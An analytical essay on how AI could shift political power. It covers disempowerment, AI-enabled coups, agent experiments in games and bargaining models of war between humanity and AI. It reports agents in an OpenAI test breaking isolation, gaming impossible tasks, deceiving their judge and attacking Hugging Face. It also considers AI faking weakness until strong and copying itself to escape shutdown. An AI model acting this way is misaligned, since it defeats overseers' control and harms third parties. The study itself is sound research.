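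A culture's dependence on people also limits how harmful it can become. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that could spread and act on an ideology without people would remove that limit.

States have had to give people education and rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in public education and both countries became democracies about two generations later. If machines generated the tax revenue, did the policing and drafted the laws, governments would lose these reasons to include people. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

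People might use one of these systems to correct the others, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a payment would move the problem into the state. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs them to keep working. With the payment, citizens would instead rely on the government for their income, which would keep them out of poverty but give the government power over them.

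Competition is supposed to drive the process, because a company that keeps slow human managers loses customers and a country that keeps human officers may fall behind its enemies. This part of the argument is convincing about work, but less so about ownership. Shareholders have a reason to replace their managers with AI, but not to give the AI their shares. Kulveit and colleagues answer that decisions may become too fast and complicated for owners to oversee, leaving them in control of their companies only on paper. Whether this happens depends on how well other AI systems could check the decisions for the owners, which nobody knows yet.

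*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. The assumption matters because gradual change gives people time to respond. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote for a while, and they could vote to tax AI or slow it down. So the argument holds only if political influence declines about as quickly as economic influence, or if people don't notice what is happening until they can no longer do much about it.

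### Would income from AI be like income from oil?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) takes its title from the *resource curse*, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with bad governments. A state that lives on such income, which political scientists call a *rentier state*, can neglect its people's schools and health without going bankrupt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), its essays explore how AI would reduce the incentive to invest in people if it became the dominant factor of production.

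Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to companies as well as governments. A law firm trains junior lawyers because it will need senior ones later. If AI can do the junior work and will probably learn the senior work, the firm can stop hiring juniors and let its human workforce shrink from the bottom up. They call this *pyramid replacement*. It doesn't require a dictator, and it could begin long before AI replaced armies.

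The analogy with oil gives the argument a body of evidence, which most arguments about superintelligence lack. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. He found support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can tax lightly and spend generously, which makes people less inclined to demand a say in government. They can also afford large security forces. Finally, oil can make a country richer without moving its people into the industrial and office jobs that tend to make them better educated and organised. The last explanation is particularly relevant because AI could take people out of jobs like these.

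Comparing countries can be misleading, however. Saudi Arabia has both oil and an absolute monarchy, but the monarchy came before the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They tested whether relying more on oil and minerals made a country less democratic than it probably would have been otherwise. They found no such effect over the long run, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, decades after it had become a major oil exporter.

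Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments later nationalised their oil industries and began collecting the money themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, political harm depends on who receives the income as well as how much there is. A government that owned the main AI systems would be in a very different position from one that had to tax thousands of competing companies.

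Norway has received enormous oil revenues and remained democratic. When drillers found its first large oil field in 1969, the country had already had universal suffrage for half a century, along with strong parties and an honest civil service. It put much of the money into a public fund that invests abroad, and politicians follow a rule that limits how much of it they spend each year. Good institutions probably explain much of why democracy survived. But Norwegians also continued to work, pay high taxes on their wages and staff their own police and army. Norway is therefore good evidence that democracy can survive a large *R*, but it doesn't show what happens when *T* and *W* collapse as well.

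Qatar comes closer to the world that Drago and Laine describe. Only about a tenth of its residents are citizens, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. The citizens pay no income tax and get free health care and education, so a state can treat people well without relying much on their labour. But the citizens have little political say. Qatar held its first election for part of a national advisory council in 2021 and abolished these elections in 2024. Qatar's economy would collapse without the foreign workers, but they have even less political power than the citizens, because employers can replace any one of them and the government can deport those who cause trouble.

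So useful people may still lack political power, and people can avoid poverty even if the economy doesn't need them. The intelligence curse is more likely to be a general tendency than a law. It could also be considerably stronger than the resource curse, because AI might replace soldiers, while oil can only pay for them. Even the richest rentier state needs people who will obey its orders.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

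In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote against the decree. Martial law lasted about six hours. Obedient machines might have sealed the doors within minutes and prevented the vote.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, develop weapons and break into their opponents' computers.

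A simple calculation shows why accomplices matter. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If loyal machines replace 16 of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Human commanders also watch each other, and many will join a coup only if they expect it to succeed. This makes a coup harder to start, because everyone is waiting for somebody else to move. Machines with built-in loyalty would act without waiting for others.

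Gradual disempowerment requires AI to spread through most of an economy, which could take decades if firms continue to adopt it slowly. A coup might need only an automated army, or a few hundred copies of a very capable system inside one company. A coup could therefore happen much earlier, while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. The new ruler would need those people until the rest of the economy was automated, and might have to govern tolerably until then.

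The machines' uniformity could also protect against coups. Copies of one model will probably all make the same decision, whereas human commanders may disagree. If the developer has trained that model to refuse unconstitutional orders, and the training works, the whole force will refuse. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems. Training one model to obey the law and copying it would be much easier than training each soldier separately, but whoever controls the training could also remove the rule from every unit at once.

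### Law, ownership and votes

People already have rights that don't depend on their economic usefulness. Most pensioners don't work, but British governments since 2011 have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. A retired shareholder can live on dividends from a company whose business she doesn't understand. Courts enforce contracts for people who are too ill to work. A defender of existing institutions can therefore argue that citizens need only keep their votes and property to live very well while machines do everything else.

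The argument is strong for a country that enters the age of AI with working courts and competitive elections. In selectorate theory, *W* doesn't automatically fall when voters lose their jobs. If votes still decide who governs, the ruler still needs a million supporters, and clinics are still a cheaper way to win them than bribes. AI income could even make her more generous, because she would have more to spend on winning elections. Citizens could also own part of the AI industry through a fund like Norway's, which would entitle them to an income that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill.

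But votes and property depend on people who enforce them. Pensioners can't defeat an army, but they have never had to, because soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, officials can ignore her orders, workers can strike and police can escort her out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes might "persist formally but become less meaningful" once AI has taken over these roles. In selectorate terms, whoever controlled the machines would be the real winning coalition, even if the official one still contained a million voters.

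The same difficulty appears in an older theory of how democracies begin, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise it, the rich give the poor the vote because they fear a revolution. Higher wages might prevent a revolt for now, but the rich could cut them again once the threat had passed. The vote is a more believable promise because the poor can use it to defend their gains later. By the same reasoning, people should try to secure strong legal rights over AI while governments still need the public. Those rights would last only if the new enforcers respected them, so a law that requires police machines to obey the courts may be worth more than a generous income that the government can withdraw.

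Rights can also survive because nobody powerful wants to take them away. The British royal family kept its palaces after losing nearly all of its political power, while the French royal family lost both, and Louis XVI was executed in 1793. A population with no leverage would have to hope that its rulers treated it as the British royals were treated, because it could not force them to.

### Predictions beyond the historical cases

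Economists usually study automation by looking at earlier inventions. Carvalho calls this *regular* political economy, which covers outcomes that are likely and perhaps bad but not catastrophic. His example is *Power and Progress*, a 2023 history by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They found that new technology doesn't automatically make everyone richer, because the result depends on whether workers can bargain and whether the machines help or replace them. They expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to create a world without work.

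Carvalho proposes an *irregular* political economy for the less likely case where AI goes much further. He describes three ways the effects could reinforce themselves. A few AI companies could absorb much of the world economy and become powerful enough to pressure countries by cutting off their AI, which he compares to a national strike. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers could undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms. People could also stop learning skills that machines already have, so human abilities would decline and AI would overtake them sooner than it would through its own progress alone.

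Carvalho thinks the destruction of indigenous societies under colonialism may be a better precedent for AI than the industrial revolution. He also mentions Japan's samurai, highly trained swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. The samurai lost their position because rifles made ordinary people more useful to the state. AI could have the opposite effect by making both experts and ordinary people unnecessary.

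Carvalho presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme, and parts of it go further than the incentives he describes. Not needing poor people gives a rich person no reason to support them, but no reason to harm them either, unless they threaten him or occupy something he wants. As remedies, Carvalho suggests that competition law could limit how much of the economy one company controls, even if its prices are low, that governments could choose some legislators by lottery, and that countries outside the United States could build their own AI. All of these need governments that still answer to their people, so they would be much easier to adopt before rulers stop needing people than afterward.

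Existing political theory offers predictions for this setting. Selectorate theory links smaller coalitions to fewer public goods, and research on rentier states suggests what may happen when governments stop depending on taxes. An analyst can put a lower *W*, a lower *T* and a higher *R* into the same model, but no country has ever had the values she would need to enter. Even the smallest juntas have relied on thousands of soldiers, and even the richest oil states have needed police. Historians therefore can't say whether the relationships found in those countries would continue, weaken or suddenly change when a ruler needs only ten people, or nobody.

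We can trust the direction of these predictions more than their size. Each step towards automation should weaken one of the reasons rulers have for looking after people, but existing data can't show how much good government would be left after the last step. Researchers could learn more by watching the early steps, while voters can still act on the findings. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of workers and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. If public spending on schools and health held up in places where the workers' share of income had fallen sharply, that would count against the intelligence curse.

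## Do today's AI agents behave in ways that political concepts describe?

There is no history of AI systems as political actors, so researchers run experiments. They put language models in charge of imaginary countries, fisheries and companies, and observe whether the models threaten, bargain and cheat as political scientists would expect.

Models might act like politicians because they imitate the people in their training text, which includes a great deal about the Cold War, or because the situation rewards it. When fish are scarce, anyone who needs them has a reason to catch them before others do, even without having read about people doing so. A superintelligence might outgrow the imitation but would probably still face scarcity, rivals or penalties. Results that come from incentives are therefore better evidence about superintelligence than results that come from the wording of a prompt,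 the text that describes a model's situation and task.

### Threats and reputations in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state, and played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so Payne could measure bluffing. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating further, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

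Reputation worked much as political scientists would expect. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of the time its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals learned to take advantage of this. It lost all four of those games against other models, even though it had the larger nuclear force.

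GPT-5.2 won six out of eight games with a deadline. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear strike on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats as a reason to expect a conventional attack. Gemini's mistake is familiar in human politics. It relied on restraint that GPT-5.2 had shown under earlier incentives, which the approaching deadline had changed.

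Deterrence worked badly in the games. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. At least one side used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

The rules of the game may partly explain this behavior. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalation also destroyed some of both sides' forces, but a model that backed down had no cities or people to save. A government deciding whether to fight a nuclear war has far more to lose, so these games are weak evidence about deterrence between real states. A researcher could test whether models respond to deterrence at all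 by rerunning the games with much heavier losses from war.

Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. When Claude played its copy, the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But GPT-5.2 and its copy also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each pair played only one game, so the results can't support a general rule about credibility. They fit the simpler idea that the effect of credibility depends on what a player is credible about, since GPT-5.2 had convinced its copy that it would be restrained.

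Some of the models' most political reasoning came directly from their instructions. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, which resembles Richard Nixon's "madman theory" that enemies will give way to a leader who seems irrational. Its prompt had described its leader as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado" in making decisions, and Gemini repeated the quoted phrase in its private reasoning. Payne also finds strong support for the theory that rising and declining powers fight because they fear missing their chance, because models reasoned this way in every game about a shift in power. However, the scenario text stated that the opportunity might not come again.

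Payne answers that every model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is a good argument that the prompt didn't determine everything, but the prompt could still have produced the reasoning that all the models shared.

The models do not imitate people especially accurately either. In a 2024 experiment that Payne summarises, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

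### Can AI agents share a fishery?

If everyone in a village can fish in the same lake, each person keeps the extra fish they catch, but everyone shares the harm to the stock. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities around the world that had successfully managed shared resources like this. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) lists the principles she drew from them, including clear limits on who may use the resource, rules made by the people who have to follow them, monitoring, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence.

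In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues turned the problem of sharing a limited resource into a test for AI called GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the test as five agents, all running on the same model, harvesting a resource that grows back each month. The agents have to balance their own consumption against the survival of the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups ruined the resource.

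Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents make laws. They wrote each law as a short computer program, voted on it, and had to live under it if a majority approved. If the stock is *S*, the total catch is *H* and the lake can hold *C* fish, the stock in the next round is

min(*C*, 2(*S* − *H*)).

A full lake of 100 fish can provide 50 in every round, and the five agents need only 35 in total, or seven each. Rehm tested eight models in 40 runs of up to 12 rounds. The group got through all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 21 runs without laws and in 30 with them. That fits Ostrom's view that people can govern a shared resource themselves, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests.

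Laws barely helped when the lake shrank to 56, because it could then provide only 28 fish, enough for four agents. The group avoided starvation in one run out of 40 with laws and in none without them. Agents often proposed expelling somebody, but when voters could see who would have to leave, only 1.6% of these proposals became law across all the lakes. Agents also tended to protect themselves. Those running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for laws they had written 85% of the time when the law turned out to expel another agent, but only 3% of the time when it turned out to expel them.

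Two changes each raised the number of successes to 11 out of 40. Some groups started with a treasury of 100 units, and in ten of their 11 successes they kept all five members by redistributing the money. Other groups could reason for longer before acting, and they expelled members in all 11 of their successes. A political analyst would find this difference familiar, since a government with savings can postpone deciding who has to suffer.

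The agents' interests were much less stable than this suggests. In a separate test, Rehm held the law and the state of the lake fixed and added one short note to the prompt. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, 91% of agents accepted their own expulsion after a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest. Wording also affects human voters, but rarely this much when their own survival is at stake.

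The form of the ballot also affected the vote. Agents approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the victim wasn't named. Most voters in the second case knew the ballot involved an expulsion, since two-thirds mentioned it when they gave their reasons.

Theories of coalitions and voting start from each actor's preferences. If one sentence in a prompt can reverse those preferences, whoever writes the prompt influences the result more than the voting rule does. These theories would describe a more capable system better than they describe today's models if its goals were firmer, but we can't tell from Rehm's experiment whether they would be.

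### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people, giving one AI agent more power than the others. Four agents shared a pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120. An agent earned one point for taking $3, while leaving the $3 in the pool earned each of the four agents 0.75 points. Taking the $3 therefore earned the agent 0.25 points more in that round, but reduced the other three agents' combined earnings by 2.25 points.

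In some games a *boss* chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but could take no more than $30. In others a *king* chose last and could take everything that was left. Borah reports that, on average across six of the models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of games among equals, 47% of games with a boss and 23% of games with a king. The average fell to 13% when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

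Limiting the leader's power had the clearest effect with GPT-5, whose groups preserved the pool in all five runs with a boss and in none of the five with a king, as a constitutional theorist would predict. But GPT-4o groups preserved the pool in every run even with a king, and GPT-4o-mini groups failed every time even with a boss. The five runs are also less independent than five groups of people would be, because Borah set each model to give its most likely answer every time.

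In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. Game theory predicts this, because after the last round the king has no future pool to protect. The king's behaviour changed with the incentive, even though its role stayed the same.

### Written rules and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules in a market where two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. Prices fell as the firms produced more, and they could raise their profits by colluding to divide the market between them.

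A simplified example with one good shows how large a penalty must be to deter collusion. Suppose two firms produce the good for free, and its price is 12 minus the total quantity. If the firms compete, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they collude, each produces 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. A written ban alone doesn't remove the extra profit of 2. If a colluding firm has a one in four chance of being caught and fined 10, the fine costs it 2.5 on average, so it earns less by colluding than by competing.

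The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. Severe collusion appeared in half of the runs that had no rule against it. Adding a written prohibition to the prompt did not reliably reduce it. The share fell to 5.6% when software checked for signs of collusion and applied penalties that the firms knew about in advance.

This is some of the best evidence that a political concept applies to AI agents for the right reason. If the models were only imitating law-abiding companies, the prohibition should have helped. The comparison is imperfect because the firms under the penalty system also received more information about the rules and how they worked. The firms could also only choose quantities, so they couldn't bribe an inspector or break into his computer, which are both normal problems for real regulators.

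### How conventions form

A *convention* is an arbitrary practice that people follow because others do, such as driving on the left. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), later published in Science Advances, tested whether models would develop conventions without a leader. The experiment repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

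With all four models, the whole group eventually settled on one letter, and three of the models got there within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The incentives explain why. If a share *x* of the group uses a letter, an agent that picks it can expect

100*x* − 50(1 − *x*) = 150*x* − 50

points. A letter that 60% use is worth 40 points, while one that 40% use is worth 10, so a small lead tends to grow. Ashery and colleagues found that a standard mathematical model of conventions reproduced the process. That model has no human psychology in it, which is a good reason to expect something similar from more capable agents that need to coordinate.

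It was less good at predicting *which* convention would win. Agents that showed no preference between two letters on their first turn still formed groups that favoured one of them. The preference appeared only after agents had built up different memories of success and failure, so testing a single agent would not have revealed it.

Small, committed groups can sometimes overturn a convention. In an earlier experiment with people, this took about 25% of the group. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter, and the share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The concept of a tipping point therefore applies to these agents, but the human figure would not have helped predict theirs. The researchers caution that their results could depend on the prompt and the models, and that letters are much simpler than norms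 about race or gender.

### Coordination without permission

In July 2026, AI agents organised themselves on a large scale outside any game about politics, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test that was meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. This effort led to the attack on the company Hugging Face.

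The agents developed something like an organisation. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed parts of the work on to others. They adopted shared terms for owning a job, vetoing an action or telling everyone to stop. The system sometimes broke down into conflicts. It is reasonable to describe this behaviour as delegation and division of labour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that treating language models as agents is a category error.

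Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Political scientists often find that people do the opposite and *free-ride*, leaving a shared job to others while enjoying the results. But METR found that agents acting as recruiters often approached agents that had little of their computing budget left and so had less to lose.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment that ruins this chance would make 200 other agents one percentage point more likely to pass. The agent gives up 0.05 of a pass, and the others gain two passes between them. If it values another agent's success at *w* times its own, it should volunteer when

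2*w* > 0.05,

which means when *w* is above 0.025. A very slight concern for others would be enough, and METR did find that the agents had a general inclination to help their peers. An analyst who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would have predicted much less cooperation.

Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it. Similarly, in Rehm's fixed-law experiment, more than 90% of the ballots included ethical concerns under every version of the prompt, but the votes changed greatly between versions. What models say about a norm therefore does not reliably predict whether they will follow it.

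METR's account has important limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run new tests on the main model. The records were so long that they had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The agents they studied probably took their vocabulary from human writing about teamwork, so imitation may have shaped how those agents organised themselves, even though nobody had asked them to.

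### Would more capable systems behave the same way?

Comparisons of weaker and stronger models have given mixed results so far. Extra reasoning helped Rehm's agents survive, but *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. In Borah's games, GPT-5 was a more destructive king than the older GPT-4o. These comparisons give no reason to expect AI systems to become better at sharing power simply because they become more intelligent.

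The case for applying a political concept to more capable systems would be stronger if its predictions held across changes in wording and several generations of models. Enforced penalties and the tendency to converge on a common convention are the most promising candidates, because both work through incentives that almost any goal-directed system would face. Willingness to use nuclear weapons or to accept expulsion is a much weaker candidate, since a deadline or a single sentence could reverse it. The exact size of a tipping point is also unlikely to carry over, because it differs widely between current models.

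The researchers wrote the rules of every game, and the penalties worked because the players couldn't change them. A superintelligence might be able to change the rules, so even the most promising results may not apply to it. In the OpenAI test, by contrast, agents put much of their effort into deceiving the system they thought would judge them. They hadn't found a general way to deceive it by the end of the period METR examined, but a superintelligence might find one.

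The experiments also provide little evidence about large differences in ability. Borah made one agent more powerful than the others, but all four ran on the same model, so that agent was no smarter than the rest. A better test would have much weaker models write and enforce rules for a strong model, then widen the gap in ability. If the rules stopped working at some point, researchers would have a first estimate of how close in ability agents must be for political institutions to work.

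## Can theories of war and bargaining describe conflict with a superintelligence?

The bargaining model of war, which explains why China might sabotage an American AI project, is also a good candidate for describing conflict with a superintelligence because its two sides don't have to be human. They need only have conflicting aims, some chance of winning and something to lose by fighting. Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people face a far more intelligent opponent, but a formal model can represent one by giving it a higher chance of winning.

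### Why a deal almost always exists

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) therefore argues that an explanation of war must do more than show that both sides expected to gain by fighting. They could have avoided the destruction by agreeing in advance on a division that reflected their chances of winning.

Suppose an AI system and humanity want the same resources, worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*. The war costs the AI *c*(A) and humanity *c*(H), so the AI can expect *p* − *c*(A) from fighting and humanity can expect 1 − *p* − *c*(H). If they make a deal that gives the AI a share *x*, humanity keeps 1 − *x*. The AI prefers the deal when *x* > *p* − *c*(A). Humanity prefers it when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *c*(H), which is the same as *x* < *p* + *c*(H). Both therefore prefer any deal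 in which

*p* − *c*(A) < *x* < *p* + *c*(H).

Some deals always fall between these limits because both costs are above zero. If *p* is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, the AI expects 0.5 from war and humanity expects 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

A superintelligence might be almost certain to win a war and lose very little by fighting. If its probability of winning is *p* = 0.99 and its cost of war is *c*(A) = 0.005, it would refuse any share below 0.985. A deal is still possible, but humanity would get at most 1.5%. If war would cost humanity 0.1, its expected result from fighting would be below zero, so even complete surrender would be better and humanity might get nothing.

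Humanity's best possible share is (1 − *p*) + *c*(A), or its chance of winning plus the damage it could do to the AI. Whether 1.5% would be a disaster depends on what the two sides are dividing. A 1.5% share of today's world output would be roughly $200 a year for each person, while the same share of the Sun's light would be over 30 million times what the Earth receives. But *c*(A) measures damage relative to the prize, so wrecking a few data centres would add far less to humanity's share if the prize were the Sun's light.

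Some of the model's assumptions are more doubtful for an AI than for a government. Fearon assumes that each side would prefer half the prize to an even chance of all or nothing. This is plausible for political leaders, who usually want to keep their power and territory, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. Developers might build an AI without this caution. Suppose it values a share *x* at *x*², so that half the resources are worth a quarter as much to it as the whole. In the example with *p* = 0.6, it still expects 0.5 from war, but it now needs a share of about 0.71 for a peaceful deal to be as good. Humanity would concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible.

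The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because one side can pay the other or they can draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that even when the prize is indivisible, the obstacle to a deal is commitment, because a lottery could settle who gets the prize if the loser couldn't go back on the result.

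### How rational opponents end up fighting

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. They may have private information that they have reason to lie about, or they may be unable to commit to the terms.

Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war, humanity puts the AI's chance at 50%, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. The AI demands at least 70% of the stakes and humanity offers at most 60%, so they fight. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other.

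Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russia's leaders refused to compromise because they were confident of winning. Japan's chief of staff, who was much better informed, put his country's chances at about even. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without ruining the plan. An AI whose power rested on a flaw in the electricity grid's software would be in Japan's position, because engineers would fix the flaw if the AI demonstrated it.

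Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of their relative strength. Real governments may not, because war is complicated and people reason about it imperfectly. Fearon suggests that this may cause more disagreement about relative strength than military secrets do. The problem would be much greater between people and a superintelligence. Even if the AI shared everything it knew, human generals might not be able to follow its reasoning or tell whether it was being honest, in which case sharing the information would not prevent a war.

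Commitment problems can cause a war even when the two sides agree about their chances. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Similarly, suppose the AI has an 80% chance of winning if it strikes first but only 40% if humanity does, and that each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. The AI will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.7, while humanity will keep it only if the AI gets no more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. People who can switch a system off, and a system that can copy itself out of their reach, might both have this large an advantage from moving first. Fearon doubts that such an advantage has often caused a war by itself. European governments believed in 1914 that striking first would help them, but they had lived in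 peace with the same weapons until then.

A shift in power creates another commitment problem. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.95 in the second period. War costs humanity 0.2 and the AI 0.05. If humanity fights now, it can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2.

If humanity waits, the AI can offer it at most all of the first period's resources, worth 1. In the second period the AI could get 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 by fighting, so humanity can keep at most 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 to humanity, which is less than it would get by fighting now.

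The war is wasteful, because the AI expects only 2 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55 from it. If humanity received 0.65 in each period and the AI 0.35, their totals would be 1.3 and 0.7, and both would do better than by fighting. But once the AI was stronger, it would have no reason to accept 0.35 when it could get 0.9. This can happen even if the AI is neither malicious nor secretive. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

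The result depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's future chance of winning stayed below 0.85, waiting could be worth more than 1.2 and the two sides could make a deal. This is a reason to limit how much stronger AI systems become, even if nobody can make them trustworthy.

These calculations treat humanity as a single decision-maker. But a company that earned billions from the AI might oppose a shutdown that was in everyone else's interest, so people could fail to fight a war even when the calculations favor one. The model also cannot predict when a war will happen. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out depends partly on chance.

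### Would AI and humanity go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He thinks both of Fearon's causes of war would be unusually strong.

Governments can count each other's tanks and study earlier wars, but there has never been a war between people and AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. If they think of AI as a docile servant, they may feel certain they would win and see no need to bargain.

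Power might also shift faster than it ever has between countries, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they might eventually improve themselves. Compromise would be especially hard if the dispute were about power itself. An AI that accepted an off-switch, for example, would be less able to resist later demands. Fearon describes a similar dispute in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a costly war.

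Goldstein adds that a war with AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a river because each side could see the limit and expected the other to respect it. Such limits are called *focal points*. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own to protect, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

He illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent limits the war. Restraint is worth 0.4*q* and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only when *q* is above one half. Without a line that both sides recognise, neither may be that confident of the other's restraint.

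To address these causes, Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a clear separation between civilian and military AI. He also considers giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to fight over or respect. This would work only if the AI needed what was inside the border, because a system with hidden copies elsewhere would risk little by agreeing to it.

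He limits his argument to AI with human-level power because he thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and its costs approach zero, the formula still gives an answer, but the answer is that humanity gets nothing. The model predicts peace mainly because war is costly, and in this case that no longer protects the weaker side.

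The model may therefore be most useful before superintelligence exists, while people can still win. Even then, they would have to notice that power was shifting, and an AI that expected to grow much stronger would have good reason to seem weak and cooperative until it did.

### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

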